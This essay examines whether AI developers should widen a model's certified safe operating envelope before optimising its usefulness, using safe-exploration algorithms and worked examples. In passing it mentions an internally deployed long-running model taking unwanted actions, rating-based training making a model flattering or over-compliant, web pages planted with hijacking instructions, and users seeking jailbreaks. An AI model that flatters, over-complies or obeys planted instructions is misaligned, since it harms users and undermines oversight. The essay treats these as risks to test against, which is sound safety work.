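# Widening the safe operating envelope before optimising usefulness in staged AI deployment

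## The decision and the terms it is stated in

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually release them in stages. Staff try a new model first, then a limited group of customers, then the public. Along the way, the company may connect the model to more tools or let it work longer unsupervised. Between stages, the company gathers evidence that the system will be safe in conditions where nobody has yet relied on it, and makes the system better at the jobs it already does. Both kinds of work need the same engineers, testers and time, so the company has to decide which to do first.

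Suppose a company's language model has worked safely for two months as a chat assistant for 400 of its staff. The model cannot browse the web or run code, and a person reads every reply before acting on it. The company could spend the next six months showing that the assistant is also safe with outside customers and with tools, or making it more accurate for staff. Better answers would benefit staff within weeks. Safety testing for customers would bring no benefit until it succeeded, but the assistant may be far more valuable to customers with tools than it will ever be to staff without them.

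The stages in this example are ordinary. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of industry practices, lists internal use, public access, the addition of tools or internet access, and finally irreversible steps, such as publishing the model for anyone to download. It advises companies to take small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's precautions in a similar way: containment for models under research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models used by staff, and protection against misuse at scale for publicly released models. A sequence like this sets the order of the stages but leaves open how far a company should improve the system at one stage before starting on the next.

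### The operating envelope

The operating envelope of an AI system is the set of conditions in which its developer has shown it to be acceptably safe. The idea comes from driverless cars, whose engineers specify an "operational design domain", meaning the surroundings, places, times of day and kinds of road for which they built the car. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats this standard definition. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed the same device for general-purpose AI models because, she argued, they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risk in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a vehicle of unspecified type. Evidence that a car is safe on a highway in clear weather does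 not show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm.

An operating envelope is like a design domain, except that it records what the evidence covers rather than what the engineers intend. A company may have designed its assistant for the public but have evidence only about its use by staff.

Five axes describe the envelope. For the company above they might look like this:

| Axis | The assistant today | What the company might add |
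|---|---|---|
| Model capability | One fixed version of the model | A retrained version, or a stronger successor |
| Access | 400 staff | Paying customers, then the public |
| Tools | None | Web browsing, running code |
| Time unsupervised | One reply, which a person reads | Tasks that run for hours |
| Safeguards | A strict filter on requests; staff chats monitored | A less strict filter |

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse some requests, monitoring its use or restricting who can access it. They are among the axes because safety evidence holds only with the safeguards that were on during the tests. If the company switches one off, the assistant leaves its envelope even if the model, users and tools stay the same.

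The axis of unsupervised time is perhaps the least familiar. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) divides it into four levels, from a system that only makes suggestions, with a person approving every action, to one that acts alone within its permissions and reports afterwards. Each successive level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The paper presents this as a design rule and does not derive it from more basic principles, but OpenAI's experience gives it some support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the failures it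 had seen.

An envelope consists of combinations, so a company cannot check the axes one at a time and add up the results. Even three settings on each of five axes give 243 combinations. If the assistant is safe for customers when it has no tools and safe for staff when it has them, it may still be unsafe for customers when it has tools, because a malicious customer will try things with a web browser that no employee tried. Khlaaf therefore asks assessors to look for hazards that arise from combinations of her categories. Her categories also include the field of application, the people a system affects and the assets at stake, whereas the five axes cover only what a company deliberately changes from one stage of a release to the next.

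A company can stop widening its safe operating envelope, but it cannot test every condition. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies 52 candidate uses for AI agents across nine lines of business in a single industry, and treats the list as preliminary.

### Seed, threshold and the two kinds of work

The remaining terms come from a mathematical statement of the problem. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, write it as follows:

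maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for every i

Here x is one option. In the paper's medical application it is a setting for electrical stimulation of a patient's spinal cord, and for the company it is one combination of model, users, tools, autonomy and safeguards. The function f gives the usefulness of that option. Each gᵢ is a measure of safety, and hᵢ is the lowest acceptable value of that measure. Nobody knows f or the gᵢ in advance, and each trial gives only a noisy reading of them. The searcher therefore uses confidence bounds, which contain the true value with a stated probability, and treats an option as safe only if the lower bound on each safety measure is at or above its threshold.

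With no information, no option would pass that test, so the search has to start from a safe seed, a set of conditions already accepted as safe. The company's seed is the staff chat assistant, which is supported by the earlier testing and two months of use. The choice of seed also limits where a cautious search can end. Sui and colleagues note that the search may never reach the best option if unsafe options lie between it and the seed. For instance, an AI system might be safe when a person checks every action and safe when engineers have built it to run without checks, but dangerous in between, when a bored reviewer approves everything.

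Widening means adding conditions to the operating envelope after gathering evidence that they are safe, while optimising means making the system more useful inside the present envelope. The technical literature mostly calls these expansion and exploitation. In an example from Khlaaf, a driverless car is required to get into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers are optimising when they make the car choose its lane better on roads it already drives, and widening when they show that the safety requirement also holds on a new kind of road.

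A safety threshold differs from an ordinary quality standard in the consequences of a breach. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, separate feasibility constraints, whose violation has no serious consequences, from safety constraints, whose violation may break equipment or kill someone. They also include a budget of permitted failures, which is zero in some methods and can be fairly large where a failure only crashes an expensive simulation. A company needs to set such a budget for each kind of harm before it can say what it would count as safe. It can tolerate some wrong answers about the holiday policy, but it may decide not to accept even one case of real help towards a biological weapon.

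### The possible orders

A company that *widens first* completes the widening, or stops it by a rule, before it begins optimising. StageOpt, Sui and colleagues' algorithm, works in this order. The company in the example would spend its six months testing the assistant with new customers, new tools and longer tasks, without otherwise changing it, and then improve it wherever the evidence allows it to run. There is always another condition to test, so the choice of stopping rule matters a great deal. *ActSafe* (2024), a method for agents that learn by trial and error, widens for a fixed number of rounds, which can run out while much is still unknown. The method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) ends its safety phase when the largest uncertainty left inside the certified region falls below a bound the user chooses, which can take longer than planned.

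*Interleaving* means that widening and optimising alternate or share the same tests. SafeOpt, the forerunner of StageOpt, interleaves them, as does the method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), where some trials enlarge the safe region and others help locate the best point inside it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines the two more tightly, using a single score that adds bonuses for exploration and expansion to the expected reward. The company could do something similar in a pilot with 200 customers by recording harmful replies and customer satisfaction in the same conversations.

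Under *goal-directed widening*, the company widens only towards conditions that might be more useful than the best one it already knows to be safe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) contrasts this with brute-force exploration, which expands the safe region in every direction. Its algorithm finds the best route that the evidence has not ruled out, then tries to establish the safety of only the actions on that route that lie at the edge of the safe region. If web search for customers is the only addition that could plausibly be more useful than the staff assistant, the company tests web search and leaves code execution alone. The rule determines only the direction of widening, so a company can combine it with either widening first or interleaving. Its weakness is that it requires a forecast of usefulness in untried conditions, and a forecast that is too pessimistic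 will permanently exclude a good condition.

The company can also *optimise first*, improving the system inside the present envelope and postponing the question of widening. According to *ActSafe*, most methods of its kind, which learn a model of their surroundings, only optimise and ignore expansion, although the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* explains that a search for the best point will still push the boundary outwards as long as that point might lie near it. Once that looks unlikely, the search can stay inside for many trials, even if the safe region could still grow. The company would then have a staff assistant that steadily improves, but it would not know whether customers would have gained more. Optimising first takes the least effort of the available plans if the seed already contains the best use, but it gives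 a poor result if the value lies outside.

### Sorting a change into widening or optimising

A change widens the operating envelope if it lets the system do something for which no safety evidence yet exists. This test is a better guide than engineers' reasons for making the change, since nearly every change ultimately aims at usefulness. OpenAI used a similar test in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which calls for a new review when a significant change in deployment conditions means that existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. The test is easier to apply if someone has marked the boundary beforehand, and in its *Frontier Governance Framework* OpenAI undertakes to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification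 for a release might no longer hold.

Faster responses are the simplest case. If the company rents more servers, staff get the same answers sooner and all the old evidence still applies, so this is optimising. Some other ways of gaining speed are harder to classify because they compress the model, which alters it slightly. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, compressed or further-trained versions of a model below the "High" capability threshold are presumed to need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

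Adding a new user group widens the envelope even if the software stays the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes the customer population in the domain in which an agent must be assessed, and a case from Tuan and Sanyal suggests why. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank, in parallel with the real process, to screen new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Testing only on customers with unaccented names would not have uncovered that fault.

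Giving the assistant internet access also counts as widening the operating envelope. The assistant can then read pages written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it, and its requests can reach outside systems. The UK government says that gaining access to tools or plugins could call for a new risk assessment.

Further training on user ratings is intended as optimising, but it is also widening to the extent that it gives the model behaviour nobody has tested. Staff mark replies as good or bad, and engineers train the model to produce more of what staff liked. The users and tools stay the same, but the old tests were run on a model that the company no longer uses. People may give high marks to a reply that flatters them or goes along with a request the model should have refused. OpenAI's presumption about further-trained models gives limited reassurance here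 because it depends on gains in capability, and a model can become more compliant without becoming more capable. The UK government lists further training, along with new tools, among the changes that could prompt reassessment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has a narrower duty, to revise its safety reports when training after the main run changes a model's capabilities.

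The last change is a less strict classifier. A classifier is a separate program that inspects requests or replies and flags dangerous ones. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Flagging harmless requests makes the model less useful. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) includes a company founder's account of users who wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, and that the model can now help with a wider range of biology tasks. The reduction in fallbacks is optimising, to the extent that the requests were harmless and the model could already answer them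 safely. The wider range of tasks is widening, though within limits. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifier still blocks work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% cut in false alarms on cybersecurity requests. It attributes part of the cut to a policy change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. The 60% figure combines the effects of this change and a more accurate classifier, and does not show how much each contributed.

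Widening and optimising are therefore never completely separate, and a company that announces it has finished widening and begun optimising will still do some of both. Some mixed changes are easier to separate than others. With a classifier, engineers can measure accuracy on harmless requests and then test the newly permitted tasks separately. They cannot do this when they train a model on ratings, because the same altered model produces both the improved answers and the untested ones. A change that cannot be separated needs the same evidence as widening, whatever the engineers intended.

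### How to compare the orders

The comparison uses three measures. One is the time to a useful result, which theorists count in trials and companies count in months. It must include time spent on conditions that turn out to be worthless and time when a safe system is not being improved.

Another term is the strength of the safety guarantee. A guarantee has a probability, a range of conditions and a set of assumptions, and a company can raise the probability by narrowing the conditions without saying so. For example, "safe with 99% confidence for staff without tools" is a stronger statement than "probably safe for the public", but it covers a smaller envelope.

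The manner of failure is what happens if an assumption proves false or the money runs out halfway. Widening the envelope first may leave a company with a wide envelope and a mediocre product, while optimising usefulness first may leave it with an excellent product that has drifted out of its envelope unnoticed. It also matters whether the company can roll back a release by withdrawing it or restoring an earlier version, since it cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

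The question of whether to widen the safe envelope before optimising usefulness comes from safe-exploration theory, the study of how to search among options when trying a bad one does lasting damage. Applying its answers to AI releases is an analogy that needs testing at several points. The theory assumes that each trial measures safety as a number, but OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on holistic judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, with test scores as one input. The theory also assumes that safety changes gradually, so that options close to a safe one are probably safe, but nobody has an agreed measure of how close a chat assistant is to the same assistant with a web browser. In the mathematics, optimising does not change how safe the options are, whereas training on user ratings can make an old condition less safe. Sui and colleagues also model the error in each measurement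 as random noise, but some of an AI company's users deliberately search for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

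## What the two orders guarantee in theory

The mathematical problem behind both orders is to find the option x with the greatest usefulness, f(x), while keeping safety, g(x), at or above the threshold h. The safety condition covers every trial as well as the final choice, so a physician adjusting a patient's electrical stimulation has to keep each setting safe while looking for the best one.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for the special case in which usefulness and safety are the same quantity. One test was a film recommender that had to find films a user would love without suggesting any the user would rate below average. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to measure safety separately from usefulness, because a robot's controller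 can follow its path closely and still break a limit on its inputs. AI deployment needs this extension too, since the most useful version of an assistant may also be the most dangerous.

### How tests at one setting certify another

If a test at one setting revealed nothing about any other, the search could never leave its seed. Both SafeOpt and StageOpt therefore assume that similar settings are similarly safe. They express this through a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves instead of single numbers. At the start, a great many curves could be the true g. After each test, curves that pass far from the reading become improbable. At any setting x, the curves that remain plausible have an average, μ(x), and a spread, σ(x), which is small near tested settings and large far away from them. A formula called the kernel fixes how strongly the values at two settings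 move together. The lower and upper confidence bounds are

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

where a larger β gives wider, more cautious bounds.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that before any test the safety of each setting has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that β is 2. A test at setting A gives a reading of 2. The process estimates A's safety at 1.6, with bounds of 0.7 and 2.5. Setting B, whose safety has a correlation of 0.8 with A's, gets an estimate of 1.3, with bounds of −0.1 and 2.7. If the lower bound must clear a threshold of 0, A passes and B narrowly fails. A second reading of 2 at A raises B's lower bound to 0.1, so B passes even though it has not been tested. After both readings, a setting with a correlation of only 0.1 still has a lower bound of about −1.8.

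Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, certified settings in just this way, with β equal to 2, when they tuned the controller of a small drone. A proof of safety needs a more carefully chosen β. In StageOpt it is

β = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

Here B limits how irregular the true function can be, s is the noise in each reading, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ is the most information the tests so far could have given about the function. With this β, the bounds contain the true function at every setting and after every test with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing δ widens the bounds fairly little, because log(1/δ) grows slowly and is under a square root in the formula. Cutting δ from 10% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from 2.3 to 6.9.

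SafeOpt and StageOpt also use a Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that safety can change per unit of distance between settings. The rule for enlarging the safe set follows from it. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. The rule assumes the worst twice over: that x is only as safe as its lower bound, and that safety falls as fast as L allows all the way from x to x′.

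### An example with levels of autonomy

In a made-up example, a company rates the autonomy of an AI agent from 0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to 10, where nobody checks its work. The safety threshold is 0. The engineers believe that moving one level changes safety by at most 1, so L is 1. The seed is level 2.

Tests at level 2 put its safety between 2.5 and 2.9. In the worst case, safety is 2.5 there and drops by 1 with each step away from level 2, which leaves 1.5 at level 3, 0.5 at level 4 and −0.5 at level 5. Levels 0, 1, 3 and 4 therefore join the safe set. The company then tests level 4 and finds safety between 1.2 and 1.6. This guarantees at least 0.2 at level 5, so level 5 joins too. Level 6 stays out because its safety could be as low as −0.8. Tests at level 5 put its safety between 0.4 and 0.8, which raises the worst case at level 6 to −0.6. Even if level 5's safety were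 0.8, its upper bound, level 6 could still be at −0.2, so there is no point in testing level 5 again. Widening stops with levels 0 to 5 in the envelope.

Level 6 could still be safe, with a safety value as high as 1.8, and level 8 might be both safe and more useful than anything in the envelope. The method cannot establish this, because with L at 1 even perfect knowledge of levels 0 to 5 would not certify level 6. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best option in the reachable region, meaning the settings that a search could certify step by step from its seed, rather than the best option overall. The seed, the true safety function and L determine this region, so the choice of order cannot enlarge it.

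The choice of L matters because a value that is too low admits unsafe levels and one that is too high excludes safe ones. If L were 0.5, the tests at level 2 would immediately certify everything up to level 7, because 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. If it were 2, they would certify only level 3 above the seed. The later readings rule out 0.5, since safety falls by at least 1.7 between levels 2 and 5, but a company that had trusted that value could already have been testing level 7. Both 1 and 2 fit the readings, so the company could not tell from its own data which was right.

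### How SafeOpt and StageOpt choose the next test

Both algorithms test only settings in the safe set. An *expander* is a safe setting x where a good result could certify a new setting as safe, which means, in the notation above, that some uncertified x′ satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. A *maximiser* is a safe setting that could still be the most useful, because its upper bound on usefulness is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.

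SafeOpt puts expanders and maximisers into one pool and tests whichever has the widest confidence interval. StageOpt begins with expanders alone, each time testing the one whose safety is most uncertain. Once every expander's safety interval is narrower than a tolerance ε, or a fixed number of tests has passed, it starts optimising by testing the safe setting with the highest upper bound on usefulness. Sui and colleagues note that any standard optimisation method could replace this rule.

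To see the difference, go back to the moment when the company had tested level 5 only once and its bounds were still wide. Levels 0 and 1 are too restricted to be of much use, and the other levels look like this:

| Level | Bounds on safety | Bounds on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 3.4 |
| 3 (untested) | 1.5 to 2.6 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 5 (one test) | 0.2 to 1.4 | 3.2 to 4.6 |

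Level 4 has a usefulness of at least 4.0. Level 2 cannot match that, so the maximisers are levels 3, 4 and 5. Level 5 is the only expander, because if its safety is really 1.4, then level 6 has a safety of at least 0.4. SafeOpt tests level 3, because its usefulness is the most uncertain quantity in the pool. StageOpt tests level 5 again, which narrows its safety bounds to 0.4 and 0.8 and leaves no expanders. StageOpt then turns to usefulness and tests level 3, while SafeOpt tests level 5. After these two tests, the algorithms have collected the same evidence in opposite orders and have the same envelope.

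In practice, too, the orders overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Berkenkamp and colleagues found that SafeOpt widens almost exclusively at first, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe region. On their drone, the algorithm began with settings close to the seed, then sampled the safe region coarsely, and only later refined the best part of it. One test can also serve both purposes. In an illustration from their earlier drone paper, SafeOpt found better settings while widening, which ruled out several candidates for the best one. StageOpt records both safety and usefulness in both stages, so its safe region can still grow during the optimising stage if a setting turns out safer than expected and the result shows that a neighbouring setting is safe. Sui and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely.

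Pooling the two kinds of test creates a problem of units. SafeOpt compares the width of a safety interval with the width of a usefulness interval, though the two may measure quantities as different as temperature and gripping force. If a company measures usefulness in thousands of dollars and safety in incidents per million conversations, the quantity with the larger numbers may determine every choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the variation that the engineers expected in that quantity beforehand. This works, but it involves judging how much uncertainty about safety counts as equivalent to a given amount about usefulness. StageOpt avoids the comparison by handling safety and usefulness in separate stages, which is its clearest theoretical advantage.

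### What the theorems promise

StageOpt has two theorems, one for each stage. The theorem on widening assumes that the safety functions are no more irregular than B and change no faster than L, that large errors in the readings are rare, and that every setting in the seed really is safe. Let R be the number of settings in the reachable region, and let t be the smallest number of tests for which

t / (β²γ) ≥ C(R + 1) / ε²

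where C depends on the noise, and β and γ take the values they have after t tests. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every test is safe, and after t tests StageOpt has certified everything that a search could certify if it knew the safety functions only to within ε.

The formula shows what makes widening slow. Halving ε at least quadruples t, and doubling the reachable region roughly doubles t or increases it further, even if the additional settings are useless. Goal-directed algorithms try to avoid this second increase. However, the formula is of little help in forecasting how many tests widening will take. With the noise level that Sui and colleagues used in their simulations, C is about 1.3. For a region of 100 settings and an ε of 0.1, the right-hand side is about 13,500, so the theorem guarantees complete widening only after more than 13,000 tests, as long as β²γ is at least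 1. In the simulations, the widening stage stopped when the safe region had not grown for 10 tests, and it never lasted longer than 80 tests.

If testing stops early in this way, the theorem no longer guarantees completeness, but its safety guarantee still holds because it covers every test from the first. Similarly, a company that stops widening the envelope after two months cannot be sure it has found the whole reachable region, but the part it has certified is as well supported as before.

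StageOpt's theorem on optimising assumes that the usefulness function is no more irregular than B and that the readings are again free of frequent large errors. It does not need a Lipschitz constant for usefulness, or any relation between usefulness and safety. Let Y be the smallest number of tests for which

(4√2/√Y) · (B√γ + s√(2γ(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of those Y tests uses a setting whose usefulness is within ζ of the best in the region that the first stage certified. The left-hand side bounds the average shortfall per test, and if that average is at most ζ, at least one test must have a shortfall of at most ζ. The guarantees of the two theorems hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The comparison excludes any settings that the widening stage missed, so a company that stops widening too soon can meet the usefulness guarantee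 with a mediocre product.

SafeOpt has a single theorem for both aims. Again with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and, after enough tests, the recommended setting is within ε of the best in the reachable region. The condition on the number of tests has the same (R + 1)/ε² on its right-hand side. The worst-case number of tests for interleaving therefore also depends on the size of the whole reachable region, and the theorems give no reason to expect it to finish sooner.

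Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proposed another algorithm that widens first. It tests settings at random from the seed for a fixed number of rounds and then optimises. It does not need L, and it can find the best option anywhere that is safe by a margin of ε, including options in a separate safe region that SafeOpt and StageOpt could never reach, but it requires a large and varied seed. If safety depends on the settings in a simple linear way, the seed needs only about as many settings as there are axes, but for a common class of smooth functions the number rises steeply with each axis. A company with evidence from only one kind of use could not meet this condition. Unlike the other algorithms, this one also guarantees that the average loss from testing inferior settings shrinks towards zero over a long run. Amani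 and colleagues caution that the constants in all the existing guarantees are too loose to be used to rank the algorithms.

### Why the order does not change the safety of each test

SafeOpt and StageOpt use the same rule to enlarge the safe set, and the proof that this rule is safe makes no use of how an algorithm picks its next test. The proof goes one step at a time. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose that everything in the safe set so far is safe, and that the rule now admits x′ because of evidence at x. Then

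h ≤ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′)

The first inequality follows from the rule. The others hold because the lower bound lies below the true value and because safety cannot fall faster than L. So x′ is safe whether the company tested x to widen the envelope, to improve the product or for any other reason. In the autonomy example, SafeOpt's test of level 3 and StageOpt's test of level 5 have the same guarantee.

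*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, with a guarantee that relies only on testing inside the safe set. It keeps a selection rule much like SafeOpt's but obtains the bounds differently, because B and L are hard to know in practice. The method generates many random functions that agree with the data and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions, while a refinement that checks how many of them determine the bounds required 674. The functions may contain sudden jumps, which matters for AI systems because adding a single tool could change safety abruptly. The method requires a new assumption, that the true function behaves like the random ones. With these bounds the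 safety proof is as short as before, and it still does not involve the order.

Experiments agree with the proof. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a method that only optimises, but within the same safe set, and with one that optimises without any safety rule. They ran all three on 100 random functions, with 100 different seeds for each function. The method without a safety rule often tested settings below the threshold, while the other two hardly ever did. However, optimising alone within the safe set gave worse results. Settings at the edge of the safe region are often not very useful in themselves, so a method that only optimises does not test them, gets no information about the settings beyond them, and can get stuck at a local optimum.

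More tests can mean more chances of an accident, so a guarantee for a whole project differs from a guarantee for a single test. SafeOpt and StageOpt apply δ, the permitted risk, to the entire run. If their bounds hold, they hold at every step, so a hundred more widening tests use up none of that risk. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* relies on the same property and never removes a setting from its safe set once it has certified it. Other methods guarantee only each test. Tokmak and colleagues balanced a pendulum with an algorithm that had at least a 90% chance of safety per test, with 99.9% confidence in that figure. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through all 20 tests safely could have been as low as 12%. None of the tests was unsafe, so actual performance was much better than the guarantee.

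Dividing the permitted risk among the tests turns a guarantee for each test into one for the whole run, but it makes the limit on each test very restrictive. Sui and colleagues did this for a rival method in their simulations, allowing a 10% chance of failure over 100 tests and therefore 0.1% for each. The method was then so restricted that it missed the best setting. Risk also accumulates across approvals when a company approves each expansion of its envelope at a fixed level of risk. Widening first can therefore be riskier overall if it involves more approvals, even though no single approval is riskier than under interleaving.

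The two orders also have different safety margins, even though their guarantee is the same. Widening tests levels near the edge of the safe region, where the lower bound is only just above the threshold. When the company tests level 5 for the second time, that bound is 0.2, compared with 1.5 at level 3. If the bounds were too high by 0.5, level 5 could be unsafe, but level 3 would still be safe. The order can therefore affect how safe each test is if the assumptions behind the bounds are false.

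Finally, both algorithms assume that a test has no lasting effect, so the company can try level 5 today and go back to level 2 tomorrow. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) drops that assumption. It studies problems such as a rover exploring unknown terrain, where each move determines which moves are possible next. A rover may be safe on a crater floor but unable to climb out. The paper's algorithm, which only widens the safe envelope, visits a place only if the place is safe and there are safe routes both there and back. For a staged release, the way back is a rollback, so a rule like this would exclude publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone, no matter how safe the model had looked in earlier tests.

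### What the experiments found

Since the theorems do not show which order finds a good option sooner, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt in simulations. They drew 30 random combinations of usefulness and safety functions on a grid of 25 by 25 settings, and started each algorithm from 10 seeds per combination, with 100 tests per run. In the simplest case, with one safety function, the two algorithms performed similarly, and they expanded the safe region in much the same way for the first 40 tests. StageOpt reached good settings sooner in more complicated cases, such as when there were three safety functions or when the algorithm learned only which of two successive settings was more useful. Its safe region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's throughout.

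Two features of the design favour StageOpt. The score was the best setting found so far, so poor results during the widening stage did not lower it, whereas every month of mediocre results hurts a company with paying customers. The safety functions also varied only a tenth as much as the usefulness function. If SafeOpt compared the raw widths of the intervals, it would have used most of its tests on usefulness only because of the choice of units.

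Amani and colleagues used a stricter score, which adds up the shortfall at every test, and ran each algorithm for 500 tests on sets of 100 settings. The ranking depended on the size of the seed. Their own algorithm beat both StageOpt and the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt when the seed was large. StageOpt did comparatively well with an intermediate seed, and their algorithm performed poorly with a small one because it could not widen the safe region far enough. A version of it without the widening phase did badly in every case. These results support some deliberate widening, but they do not establish that it has to come first. The theoretical values for the length of the widening phase were of no practical use, so the team had to tune it by hand, stopping when the safe region had not grown for 20 tests or after 100 tests at most.

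StageOpt has been tested on one person, a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. Over 10 weeks, Sui and colleagues ran 564 trials of spinal cord stimulation to improve the patient's grip. In each trial, a 32-channel electrode delivered one pattern of stimulation, and the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for the best results with that pattern. StageOpt sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, or five to seven weeks at an even pace. After about 400 trials, its patterns surpassed the best one the physician had chosen.

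This is good evidence that an algorithm can widen the safe envelope first on a real patient without causing harm, and can eventually find a better pattern than the physician's choice. However, well over half of the trials had gone by before it did. The study is weak evidence about which order is better, mainly because it had no SafeOpt arm, so it cannot show whether interleaving would have found an equally good pattern in fewer trials. The method also assumes that the patient's condition stays the same, yet ten weeks of gripping exercises might have improved the patient's responses whichever pattern was used.

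## Which order reaches a useful result sooner

In an invented example, a company expects to use its model for 26 weeks before replacing it. The service yields 10 units of value a week, and four weeks of optimising would raise this to 12. The company could spend eight weeks widening the envelope to new customers and tools, then four weeks optimising for them, raising the yield to 20. Widening alone does not change the yield. If the company optimises first, it still needs another four weeks of optimising after it widens, because lessons from the old conditions do not help in the new ones.

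A third plan splits the effort evenly between optimising and widening, so optimising takes eight weeks instead of four. The company then puts its full effort into widening and finishes it in week 12.

| Plan | Weeks at 10 | Weeks at 12 | Weeks at 20 | Total | Total if widening adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen first | 12 | 0 | 14 | 400 | 288 |
| Optimise first | 4 | 12 | 10 | 384 | 304 |
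| Split evenly | 8 | 8 | 10 | 376 | 296 |

Widening first produces the most over 26 weeks, but after 12 weeks it has produced 120 units, against 136 for optimising first. The two plans are equal at 160 units at the end of week 14, so widening first produces more only if the model stays in use beyond that point.

The last column covers the case where the new customers have no use for the service. Widening first then earns 16 units less than optimising first, and it earns 16 units more if they do use the service, so it is the better plan on average only if the chance that they will is above 50%. The ranking also depends on how much of the early optimising carries over to the new conditions. If the second round of optimising took two weeks instead of four, optimising first would also earn 400 units, and with a still shorter second round it would earn more than widening first.

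Splitting the effort earns 8 units less than optimising first in both cases. Working on two jobs at once delays the one that would have finished first and does not bring the other forward, so interleaving can only be better because of what the company learns along the way. One test can provide evidence about both safety and usefulness, and use of the system can show where widening is worthwhile.

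Such information can be worth a lot. Suppose the first two weeks of widening include a small pilot that shows whether customers value the service. If they do not, the company stops widening, optimises for four weeks and earns 300 units in total instead of 288. Widening first is then better whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If the pilot also supplies half of what the company needs for later optimising, the total in the successful case rises from 400 to 420.

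### Widening only towards a goal

Several algorithms use information about usefulness to decide how far, or in which direction, to widen the safe set. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes the trade-off between expanding the safe set and finding the best setting inside it as part of the main challenge in safe optimisation. SafeOpt and StageOpt widen the set in every direction the evidence allows. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which widens it only when the search for usefulness requires it.

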